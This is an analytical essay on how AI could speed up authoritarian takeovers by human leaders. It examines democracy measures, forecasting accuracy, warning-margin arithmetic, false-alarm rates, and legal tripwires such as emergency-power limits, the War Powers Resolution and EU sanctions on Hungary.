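Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers who use AI to predict dissent face a problem that better software can't remove. Any system that flags risky people needs a threshold. If the ruler sets it low, police harass many innocent people (false positives), some of whom turn against the government, but if he sets it high, the system misses real opponents (false negatives).

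Suppose a city has a million people, ten of them real threats to the regime, and the software is 99 percent accurate. It flags about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those it flags is a threat. The police can either ignore the list or spend months investigating people who have done nothing. Requiring someone to check every alert prevents some mistakes but gives up much of the speed. According to the Revolving Door Project, the US Transportation Department is already considering whether it can do without human oversight in some cases, and has called human workers a "limiting factor".

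Anastasopoulos and Lian think rulers tighten control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it after a backlash, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main evidence is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. Some people got a red code and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That November, anger at the restrictions grew into nationwide protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, while police detained some of the protesters.

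They argue that better software would not end this, because real dissidents are rare and people learn to avoid detection with masks, coded language and private chats. Local officials also have reasons to report that all is calm, so the software learns from false data. A president who relied on such a system might therefore believe that the provinces supported her shortly before they revolted.

The Chinese case supports only part of the argument. The Henan officials misused the codes deliberately, so that episode was not a prediction error. Economic strain also pushed the government to drop its pandemic rules after nearly three years, and it did so without losing power. The number of innocent people flagged also depends on the software's accuracy. Software that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag about 100 innocent people in the same city, few enough for detectives to check by hand, though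 people who adapt to surveillance might keep it from reaching that accuracy.

More importantly, a leader in the middle of a takeover already knows most of the people she wants to stop. The police in Germany in 1933 had lists of Communists, and anyone can find out who sits on a constitutional court. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for finding a particular person whose picture is on file. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos also agrees that AI strengthens authoritarian control in the short run. A takeover may not need longer than that, so whiplash is more likely to trouble an autocrat after several years in power than in the first weeks.

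Errors that affect many people could still help defenders notice a takeover sooner. Ten thousand people with an unexplained red code will complain to their families, their lawyers and the newspapers.

### Buying and approving software

Brookings describes several delays that slow the US government's adoption of AI. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Major changes to a system can require a new security assessment. Getting permission to survey the public about a new service can take six to nine months. Agencies also struggle to hire specialists, and outside contractors help build 72 percent of the systems in full use for which agencies report a developer.

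Most of these delays are administrative and will probably shrink. The government is already simplifying its security approval for cloud software. In 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies each gave a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. A leader who only wants to sort grants or draft orders can use such a chatbot straight away, as DOGE did. If she wants software that scores every asylum claim, someone still has to connect it to the government's databases, test it and find the causes of its errors.

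Suppliers can cause a different kind of delay by refusing. Anthropic, an AI company, would not let the Pentagon use its systems for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and GovExec reports that the administration then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. The company's role was roughly like that of a ministry lawyer who declines to approve an order. A government can replace either, but finding a new supplier and moving the work across takes time.

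### Votes, allies and soldiers

Better software won't shorten every delay. Some exist because the leader needs the agreement of people who can say no.

| What takes time | Kind of limit | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting, buying and security approval | Administrative, likely to fade | Ready-made products, simpler rules |
| Correcting the software's mistakes | Partly technical | Better software, or a leader who doesn't mind mistakes |
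| Getting a supplier to agree | Political | A more willing supplier |
| Waiting for an election | Political | A law or emergency that changes the date |
| Winning a legislative majority | Political | Defectors, or rule by decree |
| Bargaining with parties, business leaders and generals | Political | Threats, favours, or no longer needing them |
| Waiting for judges' terms to end | Political | A law that ends the terms early |
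| Securing armed force | Political, but could become technical | Machines that obey without soldiers |

AI could have drafted a new constitution for Poland's Law and Justice party in an afternoon, but the party would still have lacked the votes to pass it. According to Scheppele, coalition partners similarly restrained Orbán in his first term. Software might help a leader find out which legislators have debts or secrets, but she would still have to approach them, and any of them could go to the press.

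Iran shows how much a government can still depend on people willing to use force. After the protests that began in 2022, it installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Governments have long used foreign fighters to get around soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and the obedient machines that Davidson and colleagues describe would be a new way to do this. If governments acquire such machines, the most important political limit in the table will become a technical one.

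The political delays also slow only the steps for which a leader needs someone's agreement. They did not slow the cancellation of the humanities grants, because the administration did not ask for a vote and the NEH's acting chairman sent the letters. Many governments can audit a charity, suspend a licence or withhold a payment under powers they already have. A leader can use AI to do these things to her critics long before she needs a two-thirds majority or a general's support.

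## Calculating how much warning remains

An automated audit can hurt a government's critics within days, but the best-known measure of democracy comes out once a year. Defenders who wait for it lose part of their warning margin before they see the score. Faster measures cover fewer countries or have little record of success, and researchers disagree about how much to trust the experts behind several of them.

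### Scores, surveys and statistical forecasts

V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026. An attack on the courts in January 2025 would therefore have appeared in them about fourteen months later, and one in December about three months later. V-Dem recalculates its whole series every year, as Nord and colleagues note, so the score that prompted a warning may later change. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States scored 0.57 for 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the country had consistently scored at least 0.80 until 2017, and that two other ratings also showed notable declines in 2025.

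Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, works much faster. Several times a year it asks hundreds of colleagues to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. V-Dem published its score for 2025 about thirteen months later. The Bright Line Watch average reached a low of 53 in April 2025 and had recovered to 60 by July 2026. The group closed its next survey on 17 October 2026 and released the results before the November elections.

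These surveys cover only one country, and small changes in their ratings mean little. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* gave an initial rating of 60 for the winter of 2025–26, but the July report gives 58 for the same survey.

Statistical models are meant to give warning before a decline happens. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) estimates the risk of an "adverse regime transition" in 169 countries over the following two years. An adverse transition is a fall on a four-step scale: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. About 4 percent of countries undergo such a transition in any two-year period.

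V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the website for this project, reports how the model did in tests for 2010 to 2019. Given one country that fell and one that didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the one that fell about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The share of flagged countries that did fall is more useful to someone who has to act on the alarms. Averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, that share was roughly 45 percent, compared with 4 percent for countries flagged at random.

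That is a good result for such a rare event. But the latest forecasts on the site are for 2022–23, and a country can decline a long way before it drops a whole step. The model also uses more than 400 variables in ways that make it hard to identify what drives a prediction, so a government that reasonably asked why it received a high score couldn't get a clear answer.

*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper, may suit fast takeovers better. It presents monthly forecasts, with separate ones for self-coups, and draws on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years. But even a long record can mislead if conditions change. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, Cincotta (2021) checked ten-year forecasts that he and a colleague had made from population data, and found that they had predicted too much liberalisation between 2010 and 2020.

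A pilot index from 2026 tries to measure how vulnerable countries are to AI-amplified backsliding. It combines 117 indicators for 27 countries under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarisation. Denmark has the best score (86.2) and China the worst (28.6), and the top ten are all liberal democracies.

This ranking is less informative than it looks, partly because only 29 of the indicators concern AI. The other 88 measure the general health of democracy, and the designers included them partly so that authoritarian states would score worse. The ranking also depends heavily on how the headings are combined. New Zealand ranks 10th if strong scores can make up for weak ones, but 19th under a method that penalises imbalance. The index has no record of predictions to check, and it doesn't yet cover AI inside the executive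 branch, the development most likely to speed up a takeover.

### How well experts forecast particular events

Experts' forecasts of specific events are easier to check than their ratings. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 possible harmful events from Bright Line Watch surveys, such as election disputes that lead to more than ten deaths. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the figures were 44 and 11 percent.

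Taking the median of the experts' forecasts and correcting it for pessimism halved the error. Little scored the forecasts by their mean squared error, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, and the corrected median scored 0.10. Little seems to have tested the correction on the same events he used to fit it, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

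The median expert forecast was least reliable between 50 and 75 percent. One of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent happened, as did 13 of the 16 above 75 percent. Those totals imply that only about one of the 13 events in between happened. Little's correction therefore cut the forecast that the US Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, from 50 to 14 percent. A warning system that used the raw forecasts would raise many of its false alarms in this range.

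Since December 2025, forecasters in a tournament on the prediction platform Metaculus have also estimated the chances of 39 events that could erode US democracy. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was still tracking for 2025–26 had happened, four of them before the tournament opened. The forecasters overlooked one of the 11 for months. In January 2026 a former vice admiral filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the criteria for one question. In July two AI forecasting systems cited her candidacy, while the human forecast was still 7 percent.

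AI may therefore help defenders notice leaders' actions as well as help leaders carry them out, but someone has to check its findings. In four other cases, at least one AI system gave a high probability because it treated past events as meeting a question's criteria, but Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence sufficient. Human judges make similar mistakes. For example, Metaculus wrongly recorded that the government had deployed troops in three or more large metropolitan areas, then withdrew the question and relaunched it.

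### Whether the experts have become gloomier

If experts overestimate the chance of harmful events, they may also be rating democracy too harshly. Little and Meng point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that V-Dem adjusts for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. If years of news about backsliding had made all the experts stricter, scores would fall even if governments behaved as before.

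Little and Meng looked instead at facts that require little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists than before, but killings of journalists fell. Overall, they found little evidence of a global democratic decline in the preceding decade. They accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and that leaders elsewhere may be weakening democracy in ways that only expert judgement can detect.

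Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, reply for V-Dem that general pessimism among experts should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. In addition, few experts lowered their earlier ratings.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which rebuilds democracy scores from observable facts, finds no change or at most a modest decline in the average. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House attributes the disagreement over backsliding to the range of indicators each side uses. Knutsen and colleagues add that facts which are easy to count can mislead. Ecuador's Correa abolished term limits to seek another term, while Turkey's Erdoğan adopted them as part of centralising his power. A leader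 who knows which actions observers count can also avoid those actions. But they concede that V-Dem's statistical model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at once.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the idea on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterward. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who answered the global question first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the trend in their country's restaurants lower, at 0.63 against 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant.

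Marquardt and colleagues conclude that gloom about the world can affect experts' opinions, but not on the subject they know best. Their experiment is too imprecise to establish the second point. The confidence interval for the democracy ratings runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the one on restaurant ratings. The experiment also relied on one survey question, a much weaker influence than years of headlines. Their analysis of the experts' actual V-Dem ratings is more reassuring. It suggests that replacing this pessimistic group with an equally optimistic one would raise the typical rating of a country's trend by only about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

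The dispute matters more for claims about the world average than for a warning about one country. A slow change in standards can't explain the 12-point drop over three months in Bright Line Watch's ratings after President Trump's second election. Experts' dislike of a new president could explain some of it, and Little found that those who rated US democracy lowest made the worst forecasts. But *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that frequent survey participants and people who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others.

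Objective facts often arrive too late to serve as a warning. For example, nobody learns whether a ruling party will accept defeat until it loses an election. A dated list of events, such as dismissals of judges, can give earlier notice, although such events are hard to combine into comparisons between countries, according to a guide from Democratic Erosion (2025). A sensible observer would probably use an expert survey to notice a change and a list of events to check whether the change is real.

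### How much a partial speed-up saves

These instruments show roughly when a warning could begin. The time left after that depends on how much of the takeover AI can speed up. Suppose that a takeover lasts T months from the first visible sign to consolidation, and that AI does a share p of the work s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the new duration is

T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

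Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose a takeover would take 48 months without AI, and AI can do 60 percent of it ten times as fast. That part shrinks from 28.8 months to 2.9. The rest still takes 19.2 months, so the takeover would last at least that long however fast AI worked. The total is now about 22 months. If the response chain takes 30 months, the warning margin falls from +18 months to about −8.

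The share p is the most uncertain number. The table shows how many months the same takeover would last, with the warning margin in brackets.

| Share AI can speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43 (+13) | 39 (+9) | 38 (+8) |
| 40% | 38 (+8) | 31 (+1) | 29 (−1) |
| 60% | 34 (+4) | 22 (−8) | 19 (−11) |
| 80% | 29 (−1) | 13 (−17) | 10 (−20) |

Once AI works a few times as fast as officials, the share of tasks it can do matters much more than further gains in speed. If AI can do 60 percent of the tasks, the margin is gone at about 2.7 times officials' speed, so it matters little whether the true speed is ten or a hundred times theirs. The margin stays positive at any speed if AI can do less than 37.5 percent of the tasks.

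Nobody has measured what share of a real takeover's time went into work that software could do. Drafting and voting on laws took only days or weeks in Germany and Hungary, so the share might be about 5 percent if AI only wrote laws, which would save at most 2.4 months out of 48. The share would be far larger if software also replaced the officials who carry out orders. A researcher could make a rough estimate by listing the dated steps of a past takeover, identifying the ones software could have done, and counting only the time spent on that work, not the time spent waiting for a vote or for a judge to retire.

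Takeovers also vary in length, which a single duration doesn't show. At the historical rate, about 14 percent of declining democracies break down each year. If that rate were constant, 31 percent would break down within 30 months, before the response in the example was complete, so some defenders would be too late even without AI. If every episode ran in 46 percent of its former time, as in the example, the figure would rise to 56 percent, and defenders in the remaining 44 percent would still be in time.

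### Overlapping stages and hidden preparation

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. In practice a leader can run several stages at once, and the slowest one determines when she finishes. Suppose she starts replacing the constitutional judges as their terms end, which takes 40 months, and on the same day starts auditing and closing critical charities and broadcasters, which takes 48 months. If AI does the audits ten times as fast, they take about five months, but she still has to wait 40 months for the judges. The takeover is only eight months shorter, although AI sped up more than half of the work.

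The formula can also overstate how much time defenders have when stages overlap. A leader with only a few trusted aides may have to deal with the charities, the broadcasters and the universities one after another, at 16 months each. If AI systems let her aides handle all three at once, the takeover takes 16 months instead of 48, although no stage is faster. That is below the apparent minimum of 19 months. She could also cut the waiting time by political means, as Orbán did.

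Each month of hidden preparation shortens the warning margin by a month. If the leader in the original example finished all of the automated work before anyone noticed, defenders would have 19 months instead of 22.

Defenders can recover some of this time by noticing sooner. Suppose 14 of the 30 months in the response chain are the wait for an annual score. A survey every three months, published within a month, would cut that wait to four months at most and the whole chain to 20. The margin against the 22-month takeover would then be about +2 months instead of −8. This assumes people would act on a survey as readily as on an annual score, which they might not, because one survey is weaker evidence.

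### A simulation with a deadline of 2027

In a simulation posted on an online forum in 2026, the window for intervention closes around 2027. The simulation concerns a different danger, in which a small group of AI companies gains most of the world's economic power, perhaps without anyone intending it. But like the warning margin, it compares how fast a takeover happens with how long a response takes.

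In the simulation, the companies' power grows with their technical lead, the value of the labour they replace and their market share. The inputs include a finding that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, and an estimate that existing technology could automate 57 percent of US working hours. The public recognises the problem about a year and a half after unemployment becomes visible, and laws follow two and a half years later. Lobbying then weakens the laws, which the model represents by multiplying their strength by one minus the degree to which the companies have captured the government.

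The author treats the companies holding a 60 percent share of power as the point of crisis, which they reach around 2031 in the base case. The 2027 deadline seems to follow mainly from the assumed delays, which total four years. With slower job losses, the crisis comes in 2038 or 2041, and subtracting the same four years would move the deadline to 2034 or 2037. The author accepts that the dates could be wrong by three to five years and that the 60 percent threshold is a choice rather than a result.

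Other assumptions are also weak. The simulation extrapolates from lobbying budgets, one of which grew sevenfold in a year, but spending isn't the same as influence, and growth like that can't last long. It treats competing companies more or less as a single bloc. The author writes that the net effect of the public's reaction can turn negative, but under the stated formula that can happen only if capture exceeds 100 percent. The post doesn't describe any test of whether the model would have predicted past struggles over concentrated power, such as the break-up of Standard Oil.

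The 2027 date is therefore a poor basis for a timetable. Unlike the simple margin, however, the simulation accounts for the fact that a response can get slower as the other side gains power. In the 22-month example, the response chain stayed at 30 months throughout. If the leader's new judges and media allies added ten months to it, the margin would fall from −8 to −18 months.

### How many alarms are false

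The calculations so far assume that a takeover is under way, but most governments that set off an alarm may not be attempting one. Suppose that 4 out of 100 democracies start to decline in a given year, and that a warning system detects 80 percent of the declines and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other countries. On average, the system raises 3.2 correct alarms and 9.6 false ones, so only one alarm in four is correct.

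A reasonable guess is that 4 percent of democracies begin to decline each year. The rate since 1993 is 2.7 percent, which would make 18 percent of the alarms correct. Recent figures are higher. Democracy Without Borders lists the ten countries that V-Dem newly identified as declining in its 2025 data, and at least six were democracies: Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six out of about 90 democracies is nearly 7 percent, which would make about 37 percent of the alarms correct. But V-Dem dates the start of some of these declines years earlier, so they did not all begin in 2025.

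Reducing false positives helps more than detecting every decline. If the system caught all four declines but still flagged 10 percent of the other countries, 29 percent of its warnings would be correct. If it still caught 80 percent of declines but flagged only 2 percent of the other countries, 62 percent would be correct. Some false positives are noise. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), a paper on financial crises, warns that sampling error alone can push a country's estimated risk across a threshold.

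False alarms also accumulate. If each year's result were independent, a healthy democracy with a 10 percent yearly chance of a false alarm would have a 65 percent chance of at least one within a decade. Citizens who had lived through two or three false alarms might well ignore the next alarm, even if it was correct.

### When an uncertain alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a response. Let q be the probability that the government really is heading for authoritarian rule. A needless response costs C. A needed one avoids a net loss of L, after subtracting what the response itself costs. The expected benefit of acting is q × L and the expected cost is (1 − q) × C, so defenders should act when

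q × L > (1 − q) × C, which means when q > C / (C + L).

An alarm that is right one time in four therefore justifies any response for which L is more than three times C. The invented figures below, in arbitrary units, show how much the threshold can vary between responses.

| Response | Cost if needless (C) | Net loss avoided if needed (L) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause on a mass freeze of bank accounts | 1 | 20 | 5% |
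| Parliamentary inquiry with power to summon officials | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Suspending an elected president | 60 | 40 | 60% |

At 25 percent, defenders should order the pause and the inquiry but leave the president in office. The threshold for the pause is low mostly because the pause is reversible. If the alarm is false, the freeze goes ahead two weeks late and little else changes. If it is real, the charities still have money to pay their lawyers. The inquiry may also produce evidence that raises the probability to 60 percent or lowers it to 5.

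Defenders should look for a response whose downside is small compared with the harm it can prevent. A small downside isn't enough on its own. A public statement of concern might have a downside of 1 and avoid a loss of only 2, so it would need a probability above 33 percent, which is higher than the inquiry needs.

L also tends to shrink while defenders wait. Suppose a needless lawsuit would cause a loss of 5, while a needed one would prevent a loss of 20 if it starts now but only 5 if it starts in a year, when the court may have new judges. Over that year, the threshold for suing rises from 20 to 50 percent. A defender who waits for better evidence may see the probability of a takeover rise from 25 to 45 percent and find that the lawsuit is no longer worth bringing. If AI speeds up takeovers, L will fall sooner for every slow remedy, which is another reason to prefer quick ones.

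The rule depends on which probability defenders use. A raw median forecast of 50 percent from Bright Line Watch's experts would justify the parliamentary inquiry, but Little's correction would lower it to about 14 percent, which would not. The rule also depends on values that no instrument can supply. Financial regulators have the same problem. *Assessing Systemic Risks and Predicting Systemic Events* (Lo Duca and Peltonen, 2010) judged warning indicators for financial crises by how policymakers might weigh false alarms against missed crises.

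This weighing is easy to abuse in politics. Someone who sets L at the whole value of democracy, say a thousand times C, would act at a probability of 0.1 percent, and almost any government would meet that threshold. L should therefore include only the harm that a particular response would prevent. C should include the delay to a programme that people voted for, the damage to trust in later alarms, and the risk of provoking the behaviour that defenders fear. Parties are more likely to agree on these values before an election, when none of them knows who will govern.

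## Legal tripwires and their record

If parties agree before an election on when an alarm justifies a response, they can write that agreement into law. A tripwire is an observable event, defined in advance, that triggers a set consequence without a new political decision. It could save defenders much of the time they usually spend agreeing on what is happening and deciding what to do. Legislators in the United States and Europe have passed several laws that work partly this way, but most have required more political decisions than the legislators intended.

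### The parts of a tripwire

To guard against a mass freeze of charities' bank accounts, a parliament could pass a law that is triggered when a regulator freezes the accounts of 50 charities within 30 days. Those freezes and any later ones would then have no effect until a judge had reviewed them.

The trigger is the fiftieth freeze. The observers are the banks, which must report every freeze to a court. The consequence is the suspension. The default, if nobody does anything more, is that the charities keep their money. The reset, or way back to normal, is a ruling that a particular freeze was justified.

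Small changes to these parts can make the law useless. If the regulator counted its own freezes, it could count them late. If each freeze stayed in force until a judge struck it down, the charities would have to win a lawsuit without any money.

A precise trigger like this one is easy to evade. A president who knows the number can freeze 49 charities every 30 days. But she would need about two years to reach all 1,200 charities on her list, and would have reached only 441 by an election nine months away. A numerical limit can therefore slow a leader down even when she stays under it. It does nothing if she switches to a method the law doesn't mention, such as cancelling the charities' registrations.

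A broad trigger, such as "any measure that seriously threatens civil society", would cover both methods. But somebody has to decide what counts as a serious threat. The government will dispute that decision, and an opposition party could invoke the law against an ordinary fraud investigation. One reasonable compromise is to have precise triggers automatically bring mild, reversible consequences, and to require a court's decision for anything harsher.

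### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman designed a tripwire for emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let a president or prime minister act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then ends unless a majority of legislators approves it, and that approval lasts two or three months. A two-month extension then requires 60 percent of the vote, a second requires 70 percent, and every later extension requires 80 percent.

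A party with 68 percent of the seats, as Fidesz had in 2010, could keep an emergency going for about five and a half months before it needed votes from other parties. Ackerman expects this requirement to restrain the executive from the start, because a leader who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use her powers carefully. The requirement also makes an emergency less useful in an election campaign, since the governing party can't easily pose as the country's saviour if the opposition could have ended the emergency.

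Ackerman's inspiration was the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator but could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave after six months. The Romans named about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and by his account none broke the time limit.

No country has tested the full scheme. Ackerman thought it had no chance as an amendment to the US constitution and suggested that Congress pass much of it as ordinary law. Other scholars objected to the idea itself. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, saw a moral blind spot in Ackerman's plan, which accepts that the government will detain many innocent people for a time. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted talk of setting the constitution aside in times of danger.

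Germany's Enabling Act won 83 percent of the votes cast, which would have met even Ackerman's highest threshold. But its 444 supporters made up only 69 percent of the Reichstag's 647 elected members, including the Communists, who had been excluded. A supermajority rule should count every elected member, so that arresting some of them doesn't make the threshold easier to reach.

A very popular leader can also win enough seats to meet any threshold. El Salvador's legislature declared a 30-day emergency in March 2022, after a wave of gang killings, and renewed it monthly for years. Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024, or 90 percent. Hungary's constitution came to require parliament's permission before the government could override laws during a "state of danger". The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that this requirement didn't limit a government with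 a stable two-thirds majority (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

### The sixty-day clock

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 is meant to stop presidents from waging war without Congress. It addresses a different danger from a takeover at home, but its half-century record gives a good idea of how well a deadline can restrain a president.

A president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. On paper, the president's power to continue ends automatically after 60 days unless Congress has declared war or authorised the use of force (ABC News, 2026). The president can take another 30 days to withdraw troops safely.

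Presidents of both parties have found ways to avoid the deadline. Some administrations argued that a notification had not started the clock because they had sent it under a different part of the law, according to Lawfare. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities".

The United States began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026 and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock was due to run out on 1 May. A ceasefire began on 7 April. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing, in a new argument, that the ceasefire had paused or stopped the clock. On 1 May the president wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", although NOTUS reported that American forces were still deployed in the region and a naval blockade was continuing.

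David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Defense One (2026) that a ceasefire doesn't affect the clock, because the law refers broadly to "hostilities" and not to war. If the White House is right and new fighting would start a new count, a president could fight for 59 days at a time with pauses in between. Congress could have tried to settle the question, but Republicans said they would defer to the president (OPB, *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war*, 2026).

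The president did at least acknowledge when the hostilities had begun, which was an unusual concession according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the war powers resolution*. The law may also have some political influence. CBS News reports that a handful of Republicans helped advance a measure to restrain the president on Venezuela in January, though some later changed sides. But Janovsky called the law "fairly ineffective", and courts have mostly avoided ruling on it.

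The law's main flaw is that it relies on the president, whom its deadline is meant to restrain, to report when hostilities start and declare when they have stopped. The deadline works poorly because the law gives nobody else the job of checking.

### Emergencies that don't end

Congress tried to control emergency powers at home with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and both houses would have to consider every six months whether to end it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by legislative veto, a simple majority vote in each house that did not need the president's signature.

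In *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. POGO's *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha* explains that the court required such measures to go to the president, like any other bill. A president can therefore veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

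President Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted to end it, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency within a month of its declaration. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

Greene (2025), in *National Emergencies Act*, counts 16 resolutions that members of Congress had submitted by February 2025 to end emergencies. Only one became law, ending the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts 91 emergencies declared under the Act, more than half of them still in effect. The oldest, which allows sanctions on Iran, dates from Jimmy Carter's presidency.

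Many of these emergencies are routine sanctions that few people object to, so the number exaggerates the danger. The Act makes emergencies expire after a year, but this has failed as a safeguard because presidents can renew them. A majority in each house could once end an emergency, but since the removal of one part of the Act, a president can keep one in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law institute, says Congress also neglected the oversight it still had.

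The U.S. Congress could restore the original balance without a legislative veto by making emergencies expire unless it votes to continue them. Under one reform bill, a declaration would last for 20 days in session. That is a better default, but 20 days in session can take two months or more if the declaration comes just before a summer recess, whereas Ackerman's two-week limit counts calendar days.

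### Two European tools, one government

The European Union has used two procedures against Orbán's government in Hungary. Under Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty, a country can lose its vote in the Council, where national governments decide on EU law. The budget conditionality regulation, in force since 2021, lets the Council withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget.

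| | Article 7 | Budget conditionality |
|---|---|---|
| Opened against Hungary | 12 September 2018, by the European Parliament: 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions | 27 April 2022, by the European Commission |
| Support needed for a penalty | All the other governments | A qualified majority of governments |
| First cost | None | About €6.3 billion suspended on 15 December 2022 |
| First permanent loss | None | Just over €1 billion at the end of 2024 |
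| Time from opening to first cost | No cost in eight years | Less than eight months |
| Position in December 2026 | Still open | Lifted in October 2026 |

Article 7 has a trigger and a consequence, but every step between them requires a new political decision, and without one nothing happens. By May 2025 the Council had discussed Hungary eight times without moving to a vote, and a diplomat told Euronews (2025) that there might not be enough votes. The Council held a ninth hearing that October. For years the governments of Hungary and Poland had promised to protect each other from sanctions. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, notes that the EU has opened the procedure only twice, against these two countries, and never reached the sanctions stage. Voters removed both governments before the procedure got that far.

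The budget regulation worked faster because no single government could block it. In September 2022, the Commission proposed suspending 65 percent of the commitments in three funding programmes, worth about €7.5 billion. The Council reduced this to 55 percent as part of a deal in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax. The Council also barred new EU commitments to the trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, which affected student exchanges and research grants.

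The first financial cost under this regulation came quickly after April 2022, in less than eight months, but that was twelve years after the first widely noted warning about Orbán, in autumn 2010. The first permanent loss came fourteen years after that warning. The regulation did not exist for most of that time, and once it did, the Commission opened the case only after Orbán had won his fourth election in a row.

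Hungary had two years to make reforms before it started to lose the suspended money permanently. Just over €1 billion lapsed at the end of 2024 and a similar sum a year later, according to European Newsroom's *Hungary loses right to EU aid worth more than €1 billion*. Both losses were automatic, so no government had to vote for them. But each was only about half a percent of Hungary's annual economic output, which was roughly €205 billion in 2024.

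Hungary could also bargain over money that the EU had blocked under other rules. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said it did so because Hungary had completed a reform of its courts, but the European Parliament was unconvinced and sued the Commission.

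It is hard to tell whether the suspension helped to defeat Orbán. Péter Magyar, whose party won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026, had promised to recover the money. That may have mattered to voters, but they also had other reasons to want a change after sixteen years, including corruption. The suspension seems to have made Orbán's rule more expensive, but he still governed for more than three years after it began.

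The two procedures also differ in how they end. Magyar's government notified the Commission of its reforms on 9 September 2026, and the Council had restored the remaining €4.2 billion by 13 October. The government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). Scheppele and the law professor John Morijn argue that the EU released Poland's money too soon after its 2023 election, and should pay only when new laws are working in practice.

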